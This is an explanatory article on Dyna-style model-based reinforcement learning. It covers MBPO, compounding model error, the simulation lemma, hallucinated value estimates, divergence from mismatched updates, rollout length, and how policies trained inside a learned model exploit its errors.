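# Model exploitation in Dyna-style reinforcement learning: errors in the learned model and overfitted value functions

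## How a Dyna-style agent learns from its own model

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. An agent may need millions of steps to learn to make a simulated robot run, and that much practice would wear out most physical robots. Dyna-style agents, named after a 1990 architecture, reduce the number of real steps they need by also learning a model of their environment, a function that predicts what will happen after each action. The agent then practises on the model's predictions as if they were real experience.

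Learning from a model can greatly reduce the amount of real experience an agent needs, by up to tenfold on some standard tasks. But Dyna-style agents often learn unstably, and on some tasks they do worse than the same agent without the model. Researchers disagree about which part of the method causes these problems.

### Values and the Bellman update

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state $s$ (for a walking robot, roughly its joint angles and velocities). The agent takes an action $a$, such as a set of torques at the joints, and receives a number, the reward $r$. The environment then moves to a next state $s'$ according to a probability distribution $p(s' \mid s,a)$, which the agent does not know. The agent's policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The aim is to find the policy with the highest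 expected return:

$$\eta[\pi] = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \cdots\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the expectation averages over everything that may happen while the agent follows $\pi$. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With the common choice of 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as a reward now, and the weights on all the steps sum to $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$. That sum is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter.

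To improve its policy, the agent needs to know which actions lead to high reward in the long run, not just immediately. It uses the Q-function, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, which is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ afterwards. In modern agents, a neural network called the critic estimates the Q-function, and a second network, the actor, represents the policy.

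An agent could learn these values by waiting to see how each attempt turns out and adding up the rewards, but this is slow and noisy. The alternative rests on an observation associated with Richard Bellman: the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins proposed in 1989, turns the observation into an update. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, write it as

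$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size. The sum $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is the target, and the update moves the old estimate part of the way towards it. Suppose the current estimate is 50, the agent receives a reward of 1, and the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 60. The target is then $1 + 0.99 \times 60 = 60.4$, and with a step size of 0.1 the estimate rises from 50 to 51.04.

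Only 1 of the 60.4 in that target came from the environment. The other 59.4 is the agent's own earlier estimate of 60, discounted by one step. Training one of a function's estimates towards a target that contains another of its estimates is called bootstrapping. It makes the method fast because the effect of a reward can spread back to earlier states without the agent repeating whole episodes. Errors spread the same way. If the 60 should have been 55, the target is too high by 4.95, and training towards it adds nearly all of the original error to the estimate for the action that leads to that state.

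### The Dyna loop

The Q-learning update uses a state, an action, a reward and a next state, and the arithmetic is the same whether the reward and next state came from the environment or from a prediction. Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming*, built Dyna on this fact, as a single process that operates alternately on the world and on a learned model of it. On a real step, the agent acts, observes the result, corrects its model, and updates its values. On a hypothetical step, it picks a state and an action, looks up the reward and next state in the model, and updates its values by the same rule. Sutton counted the hypothetical steps as planning, although the agent never lays out a sequence of actions in advance.

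The first demonstrations were small. Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, placed an agent in a maze on a 6-by-9 grid, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, and gave it 0, 10 or 100 hypothetical steps for every real one. With 100, the agent had generally found the best route by its fourth trip from start to goal. Without planning, the first trip teaches only the last move into the goal, because no other move has a rewarding state after it, and each later trip adds about one more move. With planning, the agent works backwards from the goal inside its model while it is still walking. Halfway through the second trip it already had a sensible policy for much of the maze. (This version kept a table of state values and a separate policy, closer to today's critic and actor than to a single table of Q-values.)

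Sutton also tested what happens when the model goes out of date. In one experiment a short path closed after 1,000 steps and a longer one opened. Two agents that used Q-learning found the detour after about 800 more steps, while the agent with the separate policy collected almost no further reward. In the other experiment a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps and the old route stayed open. Only an agent with an exploration bonus found the shortcut. The bonus was an extra reward for each action that grew with the square root of the time since the agent had last tried it.

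If a path has closed but is still in the model, the agent walks into the obstacle and corrects the model. But the agent has no reason to try a newly opened path that the model lacks, so it gets no evidence of the error. The bonus solves this problem, but it makes the agent spend some of its time on actions that look worse.

Early work on Dyna already allowed for a wrong model. The abstract of the 1991 paper *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, the best-known statement of the architecture, describes planning with "ofttimes incorrect world models". But Sutton's agents stored everything in tables with one entry for each state and action, so a wrong entry was wrong only about that state and action. A neural network has no separate entries, so correcting its output for one input also shifts its output for others. Sutton pointed out that the convergence theory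 for tables did not directly apply to networks, though he expected the architecture to carry over.

### MBPO, the modern standard case

Dyna's approach eventually carried over to neural networks. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), which has become the reference point for Dyna-style agents that use neural networks. Most of the dispute about why such agents fail concerns MBPO or related methods.

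MBPO adds synthetic data to an existing model-free algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). SAC stores past transitions in a replay buffer and trains on random batches from it, so it can reuse each real step many times. It alternates between updating the critic and updating the policy. The critic update moves Q-values towards a bootstrapped target that takes the next action from the current policy instead of explicitly maximising over actions. The policy update moves the policy towards a distribution in which an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its Q-value, which favours highly valued actions while leaving some randomness for exploration. MBPO without the synthetic data is just SAC, which makes controlled comparisons fairly easy.

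The full loop runs as follows.

1. The agent takes an action in the real environment and stores the transition in the replay buffer.
2. At intervals, it retrains its model on everything in the buffer.
3. It draws states at random from the buffer and starts a short rollout from each: the current policy chooses an action, the model predicts the reward and next state, and the process repeats for $k$ steps. The results go into a second, synthetic buffer.
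4. It draws batches that mix real and synthetic transitions and uses them for many SAC updates of critic and policy, then returns to the real environment.

The model in step 2 is an ensemble, usually of seven networks. Each network outputs a mean and a variance for the next state and reward, so that it can represent noise in the environment. Each also trains on its own random resample of the data, so their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ where they are scarce. (This resampling is called a bootstrap, but it is unrelated to bootstrapped targets.) MBPO picks one of the networks at random for every predicted step. This gives some protection against a policy that exploits one network's errors, because the other networks make different predictions, but it does not protect against an error that all seven share.

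MBPO's main design decision was to start rollouts from stored states. Earlier methods often started them at the beginning of the task, so a 1,000-step task required either 1,000 consecutive predictions or a shortened version of the task. MBPO replaces a few long rollouts with many short ones that start from states across the agent's past experience. Sutton's scheme is the special case of one-step rollouts ($k=1$). Janner and colleagues chose short rollouts partly because of a bound they had derived on the harm that model error can do. On Hopper, a one-legged simulated robot, their best schedule lengthened rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but single-step rollouts throughout kept much of the benefit.

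As *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) makes explicit, the replay buffer has two uses in this arrangement. The model is trained on it, so its contents determine where the model is accurate. Rollouts also start from states stored in it, so its contents affect which parts of the environment the synthetic data cover. The actions in those rollouts come from the current policy, whereas many of the stored actions came from older and usually worse policies. Synthetic data are therefore closer to on-policy data than the buffer is. This helps in training the critic, which must estimate the current policy's return, but it also means that the model must often predict the results of actions the agent has not tried in those states.

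Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) list typical settings for MBPO in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, where they found that it fails on many tasks outside the benchmark that made it well known. The discount is 0.99, the replay buffer holds a million transitions, and each batch contains 256 transitions. Of the model's seven networks, the five "elite" ones make the predictions. For each real step, the agent generates 400 one-step rollouts and performs 20 updates on batches that are 95% synthetic. The number of updates per real step, called the update-to-data ratio or replay ratio, is 1 for ordinary SAC. Janner and colleagues used between 20 and 40 for MBPO, which is more than model-free algorithms can usually tolerate.

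MBPO's twenty batches of 256 make 5,120 training examples per real step, of which 256 are real and 4,864 synthetic. Ordinary SAC trains on one batch per step, so it also uses 256 real examples. MBPO therefore uses real data at the same rate as SAC and adds nineteen times as much synthetic data. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil retrain the model every 250 steps, and in that interval the agent generates 100,000 synthetic transitions and makes 5,000 updates with the model unchanged. The ratio of synthetic to real data is within the typical range of 5 to 20 given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which describes real transitions as "essential anchors against model bias".

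When the model is good enough, the agent can learn from much less real data. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO reached after 300,000 real steps the performance that SAC reached after 3 million. To test whether the extra updates alone explained MBPO's speed, Janner and colleagues ran SAC on Hopper using only real data, with similarly high update-to-data ratios. SAC learned slightly faster than usual but still much more slowly than MBPO, so the synthetic data contributed something that repeated use of the real data did not.

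### Two functions that can be wrong, and a policy that searches both

A model-free agent has one learned estimate of how good things are, its critic. A Dyna-style agent has the critic and the model, and in a synthetic transition it uses both. On a real transition, the reward and next state in the target are facts. On a synthetic one they are predictions, $\hat r$ and $\hat s'$, and the target becomes $\hat r + \gamma Q(\hat s', a')$. For a single transition, holding the next action $a'$ fixed, its error splits into three parts:

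$$\underbrace{(\hat r - r)}_{\text{wrong reward}} + \underbrace{\gamma\left[Q^\pi(\hat s',a') - Q^\pi(s',a')\right]}_{\text{wrong next state}} + \underbrace{\gamma\left[Q(\hat s',a') - Q^\pi(\hat s',a')\right]}_{\text{wrong critic}}$$

Here $Q^\pi$ is the true value and $Q$ is the critic's estimate. The first two parts come from errors in the model. The second depends on how much the error in the predicted next state matters. Predicting a foot's position a centimetre too high may change nothing, or it may determine whether the agent walks or falls. The third part is the critic's error at $\hat s'$, the state predicted by the model, which may be one that the agent has never visited or that the environment cannot produce.

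The parts also affect one another. In *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) traced one of MBPO's failures to predicted rewards that were far too low. They found that these predictions lowered the critic's value estimates, which in turn limited the variety of real experience the agent then collected.

The policy has no access to these errors. Training makes it more likely to choose actions with high estimated values, and an action can have a high estimate because it is good or because the estimate is too high. This is a problem even when the estimates are right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes it for business decisions, where the project with the best forecast tends to do worse than predicted, but the argument holds for any choice among noisy estimates.

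If every action in a state has a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent Gaussian error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then no single estimate is biased. But the agent picks the action with the highest estimate, and that estimate is too high on average.

| Actions to choose from | Average overrating of the best-looking action |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
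| 1,000 | 3.24 |

Each figure is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a normal distribution. Grossmann (2022), in *Distribution of the maximum of random variables*, derives the density of that maximum, $n f(x) F(x)^{n-1}$, where $f$ is the density of one draw and $F$ its cumulative distribution, and integrates it numerically for $n = 1{,}000$. Only the number of candidates changes between rows, not the quality of the estimates, so a search over more candidates selects one whose value is, on average, more overestimated.

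The direction of the effect does not depend on the Gaussian shape or the equal true values. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The best-looking action has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best action, and a true value no higher. Its estimate therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as the truly best action's estimate exceeds its own. That excess is zero on average for the truly best action, so it is at least zero on average for the best-looking one.

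The table shows something close to the worst case for how much the best-looking action is overrated. The overrating is smaller if one action is clearly better than the rest, because that action will usually be chosen despite the errors. It is also smaller if the errors are positively correlated, and in a neural network they will be, since similar actions get similar estimates. A robot with continuous torques has infinitely many actions, but their errors are far from independent. SAC's policy also reduces the effect by spreading its probability over several actions, whereas the example always takes the top one. However, the agent has two sources of error, which increases the overrating. If model and critic each contribute an independent error of standard deviation 1 to an action's value, the combined standard deviation is 1.41, and the best-looking of ten actions is overrated by about 2.2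 instead of 1.5.

Bootstrapping then carries the inflated value into the target. With ten actions and a discount of 0.99, overrating the next state by 1.54 makes the target too high by 1.52. If this error were added at every state and nothing corrected it, the overestimate $b$ would settle where $b = 0.99\,(b + 1.54)$, at about 152. That is more than the highest possible return in a task whose rewards never exceed 1. The main safeguard in real agents is experience. An agent that overrates an action tends to try it, the lower-than-expected result enters the replay buffer, and the estimate comes down. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil give this as the reason ordinary online learning usually limits overestimation.

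If the model overestimates the result of an action, practice inside the model can't correct the error, because trying the action there produces the same overestimate. The agent can repeat the action thousands of times before the model is next retrained. Only trying it in the real environment can expose the error, and real transitions make up one in twenty of those used to train the critic and policy.

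Researchers have proposed five explanations for the failures of Dyna-style agents. Errors in the model may compound along a rollout and pass through the bootstrapped targets into the critic. The policy may learn to exploit the model's errors, because training inside the model favours any behaviour whose results the model overestimates. The agent's data may be too narrow, leaving both the model and the critic unreliable for behaviour unlike that of past policies. The value function may overestimate actions that the agent has never tried, however accurate the model is. Or the model may have the wrong training target, so that it predicts most of the next state accurately but misses the few details that the return depends on.

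## The case that model errors compound and corrupt the value function

Small errors at each step of a model's rollout can grow into large ones, because each prediction becomes the input for the next. Some researchers blame this compounding for the failures of Dyna-style agents. They argue that the rollout drifts into states the environment would never produce, and the critic then learns from those states as if they were real.

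### How fast small errors grow

Suppose a model predicts the next state correctly 99% of the time, its mistakes are independent, and a single mistake makes every later prediction wrong. The probability that an entire rollout is correct is then $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$ for 10 steps, $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$ for 100 steps, and about one in 23,000 for a full 1,000-step task.

When states are continuous, no prediction is exactly right, so the size of the error matters more. If a quantity grows by a factor of 1.10 per step and the model has learned 1.12, the prediction is less than 2% too high after one step, 20% too high after ten, and about 2.5 times the true value after 50, since $(1.12/1.10)^{50} \approx 2.46$. But if the true factor is 0.90 and the model has learned 0.92, the true and predicted values both shrink towards zero, and the gap between them peaks at about 9% of the starting value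 after 11 steps.

Compounding therefore depends on the system as well as on the model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a general rule, which goes back to a 2018 analysis by Asadi and colleagues. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest one-step error, and let $L$ be the most by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. After $H$ steps the error is at most

$$\epsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \cdots + L^{H-1}) = \epsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

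With $L = 1.10$, a one-step error $\epsilon$ of 0.001 can grow to more than 1 within 50 steps. With $L$ below 1, the total error never exceeds $\epsilon/(1-L)$.

A learned model's errors can also compound, as Talvitie (2016) illustrates in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* with a simple video game called Shooter. A spaceship fires at three targets, each with a small bullseye that moves from side to side. The model predicts each pixel from the current image alone, which doesn't show which way a bullseye in the middle will move next. The model can predict everything else perfectly, and its one-step error is as low as its design allows. But its first wrong bullseye produces an image that the game would never show. The model wasn't trained on such images, so its next prediction contains more errors, and the one after that more still. Within a few steps whole targets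 disappear from its predictions, and the model is useless for deciding where to shoot.

### From wrong states to wrong values

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, converts a one-step error rate into a limit on the error in values. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that in every state the model's expected reward is off by at most $\epsilon_R$, and that the model puts at most a share $\epsilon$ of the next state's probability in the wrong place. Then for any policy,

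$$\left|V^\pi(s) - \hat V^\pi(s)\right| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ in the real environment and $\hat V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return in the model.

The effective horizon is squared because one factor is the amount of future reward that a single mistake can lose, and the other is the number of steps on which a mistake can happen. Let $b$ be the largest value error in any state. One step adds a reward error of at most $\epsilon_R$. The misplaced share of probability, $\epsilon$, can replace the best possible future, worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, with one worth nothing, which adds an error of at most $\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The value error already present at the next state adds at most $\gamma b$. So $b \le \epsilon_R + \gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma) + \gamma b$, which gives $b \le \epsilon_R/(1-\gamma)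 + \gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$.

For the 99% model with a discount of 0.99, the lemma limits the error to 99, when the highest possible return is 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain why the limit is so loose. The standard proof lets the model misplace a fresh 1% of the probability at every step, so that after 100 steps it has misplaced all of it and still continues. They instead track how much probability the real and simulated state distributions still have in common. After $t$ steps this is at least $(1-\epsilon)^t$, the same calculation as $0.99^t$ above. When the rewards are correct, the limit becomes

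$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)}$$

| Probability misplaced per step | Limit from the simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 99 | 49.7 |
| 5% | 495 | 83.2 |

The discount in the table is 0.99, so the highest possible return is 100 in every row. Lobel and Parr also prove that the limit cannot be made any lower. In their example, the agent stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 per step, but in the model it has a small chance at each step of moving to a state with no reward and no exit. Most prediction errors have a far smaller effect than the limit allows, though a model that sometimes predicts a fall when the robot would have stayed upright comes fairly close. If the agent adopts the policy that is best in the model, its return can fall short of the truly best policy's by up to twice the limit.

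*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) gives a similar cap for tasks that end in a single score between 0 and 1. Errors in the simulated states can add at most $\min(1, H\epsilon)$ to the error in the predicted score.

### MBPO's case for short rollouts

Janner and colleagues derived a similar limit for MBPO's branched rollouts, which follow the old policy in the real environment and then switch to the current policy in the model for $k$ steps. If $\eta^{\text{branch}}[\pi]$ is the return under this scheme and $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, the real return satisfies

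$$\eta[\pi] \ge \eta^{\text{branch}}[\pi] - 2r_{\max}\Bigg[\underbrace{\frac{\gamma^{k+1}\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2}}_{\text{old start states}} + \underbrace{\frac{(\gamma^k+2)\,\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}}_{\text{changed actions}} + \underbrace{\frac{k(\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi)}{1-\gamma}}_{\text{model error}}\Bigg]$$

Here $\epsilon_m$ is the model's error on data collected by the old policy, and $\epsilon_\pi$ is the largest difference between that policy and the current one. The start-state term arises because rollouts begin in states the old policy visited. It shrinks as $k$ grows, since longer rollouts give the current policy more time to move away from those states. The changed-actions term accounts for the two policies choosing differently in the same state. The model-error term grows in proportion to $k$. It includes $2\epsilon_\pi$ because the model may be wrong about anything the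 current policy does differently.

Branching has one clear advantage over full-length rollouts, whose corresponding bound multiplies the model's error by the squared horizon. With branching, $k$ replaces one of the two horizon factors.

But the bound is still always tightest at $k = 0$, which means not using the model at all. Adding one more step to the rollout reduces the start-state and changed-actions terms by a combined $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi/(1-\gamma)$, which is at most $\epsilon_\pi/(1-\gamma)$, but increases the model-error term by at least $2\epsilon_\pi/(1-\gamma)$, even if the model is perfect on the old data.

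The assumption responsible is that every change in the policy makes the model worse by the largest possible amount. Janner and colleagues tested this by training a model on data from one policy, then improving the policy further without retraining the model. The model's error rose as the new policies moved away from the old one, but it rose more slowly when the model had more training data. They used the measured slope to estimate the model's error on the current policy, $\epsilon_{m'}$, and put it in place of $\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi$. The penalty in brackets then simplifies to

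$$\frac{\gamma^k\,\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\,\epsilon_{m'}}{1-\gamma}$$

An extra step now helps whenever $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi$ is greater than $\epsilon_{m'}$. This justifies some use of the model, but the best length depends on the ratio of the two errors. With a discount of 0.99, it is 11 steps if $\epsilon_{m'}$ is 90% of $\epsilon_\pi$, and 69 steps if it is half. The measurement is also only a proxy, because it uses the model's prediction loss instead of the distance between distributions in the bound.

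The choice of short rollouts rests mostly on experiments. Janner and colleagues found that single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit on Hopper. Their model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts on that task, but these gave worse results than shorter ones, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning. When they fed the actions from a real 450-step hopping sequence through the model 1,000 times, the predictions spread apart and the regular hopping motion faded. Their published settings use rollouts of at most 25 steps, on tasks that last 1,000 steps.

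### Training a model on its own predictions

Researchers can also train the model to recover from its mistakes instead of shortening the rollout. Talvitie introduced hallucinated replay for this purpose in 2014. It runs the same actions in the environment and the model side by side. At each step, the training input is the model's predicted state, which may be wrong, and the target is the real next state. In Shooter, the model receives an image with a misplaced bullseye and learns to predict a next image with intact targets. It still gets the bullseyes wrong, but the targets no longer disappear.

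Talvitie proved in 2016 that the error a model makes when given its own predictions as input can bound the error in values more tightly than the usual one-step error can. The proof requires a deterministic environment and a policy whose actions don't depend on the state. Many environments are stochastic, and most Dyna-style agents choose actions based on the state. If the environment tosses a coin once and leaves it as it fell, even a perfect model will sometimes predict heads when the real coin shows tails. Hallucinated replay, which trains the model to predict real next states from its own predicted states, then teaches it that heads turns into tails.

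In Talvitie's experiments, the agent planned before each action by simulating 50 random rollouts of 15 steps, so it wasn't a Dyna-style agent. When the bullseyes moved, ordinary training produced a model that was useless for planning, while hallucinated training led to a good policy. Ordinary training did better when the bullseyes were fixed and the model could represent them perfectly.

The method could also become unstable. When one model handled every step of the rollout, performance fell as the training rollouts grew longer, even though a perfect model was possible. If a predicted image is missing a target that appears in the real next image, the model learns that targets can appear from nowhere, which causes new errors in the next round of training. Using a separate model for each step avoids this feedback but takes considerably more resources. Most researchers who trained models this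 way kept the training rollouts short.

### Hallucinated values

Better training reduces model errors but rarely removes them. *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee et al., 2024) examines how the remaining errors affect the critic. If the model predicts a state that the agent can never reach, no real experience will correct that state's value. The value depends only on how the critic was initialised and how it generalises from other states, but it is still used in bootstrapped targets. According to the paper's Hallucinated Value Hypothesis, agents learn worse policies when they update the values of real states towards the values of simulated ones. Long rollouts make unreachable states more likely, but a single wrong step can produce one.

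One test of this idea used an agent that runs its model backwards. A predecessor model takes a state and an action and predicts the state that came before. Starting from a real state, the agent simulates a chain of earlier states. It updates the value of each one towards the predicted rewards along the chain plus the value of the real state at the end, so every target uses the value of a state the agent has visited. If a simulated state is impossible, the bad update mostly affects a state the agent will never be in, though some of it may spread to real states through generalisation.

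The first test used Borderworld, a 42-by-42 grid with a goal in the centre and a border that the agent can't enter. The model was perfect except that it predicted the agent could move into the border. Every initial value was 1, the same as the reward for reaching the goal. Agents that updated the values of real states towards those of simulated states improved briefly and then stalled. After 100,000 steps, they still assigned high values to the squares beside the border and kept walking towards the border.

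These conditions were designed to cause the failure, so the tests on standard tasks are more informative. In Cartpole the agent must balance a pole on a cart, in Catcher it must catch falling objects, and in Puddleworld it must reach a goal while avoiding puddles. In these tests the model was a neural network trained on 100,000 real transitions, with no added flaw, and the starting values were random. The table compares each planning method with Q-learning without a model.

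| Planning method | Updates real states towards simulated ones? | Borderworld | Cartpole | Catcher | Puddleworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, one-step updates | Yes | Stalled | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Forward, multi-step updates | Yes | Stalled | Not better | Worse | Worse |
| Backward chain, one-step updates | Sometimes | Stalled | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Backward, a single step only | No | Learned | Better | Better | Worse |
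| Backward chain, multi-step updates | No | Learned | Better | Better | Better |

The Catcher results fit the hypothesis exactly. In Puddleworld, avoiding hallucinated values wasn't enough. The single-step backward agent also avoids them but still did worse than Q-learning, probably because it spread value information too slowly. The multi-step backward agent spreads it faster, so part of its advantage may have nothing to do with hallucinated values.

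Aminmansour and colleagues then kept updating the model during training, once every 32 steps. The multi-step backward agent stayed ahead on Catcher and Puddleworld, but results on Cartpole were mixed. Forward one-step planning did well there when each rollout stopped after one step, and very poorly otherwise. Stopping after one step is the original Dyna method, which updates real states towards simulated ones, so such updates aren't always harmful. Continued learning also can't be relied on to correct every error, because an agent avoids actions whose hallucinated values are too low, much as Sutton's agents without an exploration bonus missed the new shortcut.

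A backward model predicts which state probably came before, which depends on how the agent has been behaving, so the correct prediction changes as the policy improves. The experiments partly avoided this problem by collecting the original training data under a fixed policy. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes another option, a 2020 successor to MBPO that simulates both backwards and forwards from real states, so that neither branch has to be as long as the whole rollout.

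### Why planning can diverge where replay does not

Bad targets can also make the critic's values grow without limit. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) showed this in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* by comparing a learned model with a replay buffer. In a buffer of complete episodes, the next state in one transition is usually the starting state of another, so the critic trains on that state too and can correct its value. A learned model may predict a next state that is rare in the buffer or missing from it. The critic then uses that state's value in its targets but seldom or never updates it directly.

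Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that uniform replay of complete episodes is stable when the value function is linear in fixed features. They also proved that the same algorithm can diverge if it replays the starting states but takes the next states from a model. This is a case of the deadly triad, the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and training on states that don't match the policy's distribution.

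The example has two states and a critic with a single weight $w$, which estimates the value of state 1 as $w$ and state 2 as $2w$. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight is 0. If every update starts from state 1 and the model predicts a move to state 2, the target is $0.99 \times 2w = 1.98w$, nearly twice the current estimate. Raising the value of state 1 means raising $w$, which also raises the value of state 2 and so the next target. Updates from state 2 would bring $w$ back down, but the agent never makes any.

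This can happen even with a perfect model. Suppose that each state leads to either state with equal probability, and the model predicts this correctly. The average target is $0.99 \times 1.5w = 1.485w$, which is above the estimate for state 1 and below the estimate for state 2. If updates start equally often from both states, the weight shrinks to 0 as it should. If more than about 68% of them start from state 1, it grows without limit. Van Hasselt and colleagues emphasise that the cause is the mismatch between the sampled states and the dynamics, not inaccuracy in the model.

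This explanation differs from compounding error and implies a different remedy. Longer rollouts would reduce the mismatch by training the critic on the states that the model predicts, but those states become less realistic with each step. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggested using models to plan backwards or to choose actions directly, without training the critic on forward predictions. In a small maze of four rooms, backward planning learned faster than forward planning at first. In the version without random moves, forward planning later caught up and matched replay, while backward planning ended slightly behind.

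Van Hasselt and colleagues also compared two complete agents on 26 Atari games. SimPLe, a model-based agent also from 2019, trained its policy only on simulated data. Rainbow DQN, which they adjusted to learn from less data, used replay and no model. Rainbow matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 real steps and was about 25% ahead after 100,000, although it trained on 3.2 million replayed transitions and SimPLe trained on 15.2 million simulated ones. This was good evidence at the time that replay could compete with a learned model. It was not good evidence that divergence was the reason, because the agents differed in many ways and SimPLe's training was stable. On simulated robots, the model-based agent MBPO, published in the same month, did beat a replay-only agent that made a similar number of updates.

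### What short rollouts give up

Short rollouts are the usual answer to compounding model errors, and MBPO's results support their use, but an earlier study showed that they can limit what the agent gains from planning. Holland, Talvitie and Bowling (2018), in *The Effect of Planning Shape on Dyna-style Planning in High-dimensional State Spaces*, gave a Dyna-style agent a perfect model of six Atari games, a copy of the emulator. For each real step, the agent simulated one step from each of 100 stored states. In five of the six games, this was little better than making the same number of extra updates on real data, because a single step from a familiar state mostly produces data like those already in the buffer.

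The agent scored higher in every game when it spent the same 100 simulated steps on fewer, longer rollouts. With 100,000 real frames, its scores approached those of a model-free agent trained on 10 million. In longer rollouts, the agent reached unfamiliar situations and saw the later consequences of its actions.

Holland and colleagues found that medium-length rollouts usually worked best with learned models. In Asterix, for example, performance peaked at ten rollouts of ten steps and was lower with shorter or longer rollouts. Space Invaders was the exception, because the model predicted bullets poorly. When the agent learned its model during play, it consistently beat the extra-updates baseline in only three of the six games.

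One-step model rollouts helped MBPO on Hopper much more than they helped agents playing Atari games. This may be because a robot with continuous torques nearly always tries actions that aren't in its replay buffer, whereas an Atari game has at most 18 actions. The Hopper result doesn't establish that one step is enough in general. Short rollouts also rely more on the critic's value estimates, and stopping early can itself cause value errors if the critic bootstraps from states on which it has never trained.

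Later agents adapt the rollout length instead of fixing it. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* modifies MBPO so that each rollout's length depends on where the model appears reliable. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses long rollouts by default, for an agent that learns from a fixed dataset, and stops each one when the model's uncertainty passes a threshold. Contrary to MBPO's reasoning, it favors long rollouts because they reduce the effect of the critic's error. If the agent adds up predicted rewards for $H$ steps before using the critic's estimate, the critic's error is multiplied by $\gamma^H$. With the usual discount of 0.99, little more than a third of the error remains after 100 steps.

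Researchers have also slowed the growth of errors by changing the model. *SkyJEPA* (2026), which models small four-rotor drones, compares predictions made from the model's own outputs with predictions made from real states. The gap between them grew more slowly when the model predicted in a learned, compressed representation of the state. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews the available remedies and finds that none eliminates compounding, which it describes as especially severe in visually complex scenes and tasks with a lot of physical contact.

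The useful length of a rollout now varies greatly between models. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) trains robot policies that act on camera images and instructions. Longer rollouts produced better policies across the whole range tested, probably because the only reward is for completing the task and short rollouts often end before reaching it. A comparison model's predictions had drifted noticeably after 50 steps on several tasks. By step 100, they were severely corrupted in all three examples from one set of long tasks.

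## The case that the policy seeks out the model's errors

A model that is right nearly everywhere can still mislead an agent if training favours the few actions that the model gets wrong. Suppose a model correctly predicts the results of 999 actions out of 1,000 and greatly overestimates the reward for the remaining one. An agent that acts at random chooses that action about once in 1,000 steps, but an agent that optimises its policy inside the model ends up choosing it every time. Researchers who blame this effect, called model exploitation, for the failures of Dyna-style agents argue that a low average error gives little protection, because training steers the policy towards actions whose rewards the model overestimates.

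Model errors can compound even when the actions are fixed in advance, but exploitation requires a policy that adapts to the model's predictions. Short rollouts limit compounding but do not rule out exploitation, because a single wrong prediction can inflate the critic's value estimate for an action.

### Early examples

The problem predates deep learning. Schneider's 1996 paper *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning* studied a simulated cart that had to reach a target quickly without dropping the pole balanced on it. Schneider fitted a model to 50 data points recorded while a simple controller kept the pole upright near the target. A planner that treated this model as correct succeeded when the cart started at a distance of 12, but dropped the pole when it started further away. The best route in the model passed through pole angles and speeds far from any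 in the data.

Schneider then had the planner account for the uncertainty in each of the model's predictions. Where data were scarce, the possible next states included failures, which carried a penalty of a million, so the planner avoided those regions. With the same 50 points, the cart reached the target from a distance of 17, and the pole never tilted more than 0.13 radians (about 7 degrees). Two more rounds of learning roughly halved the cost of the manoeuvre, and the pole never fell.

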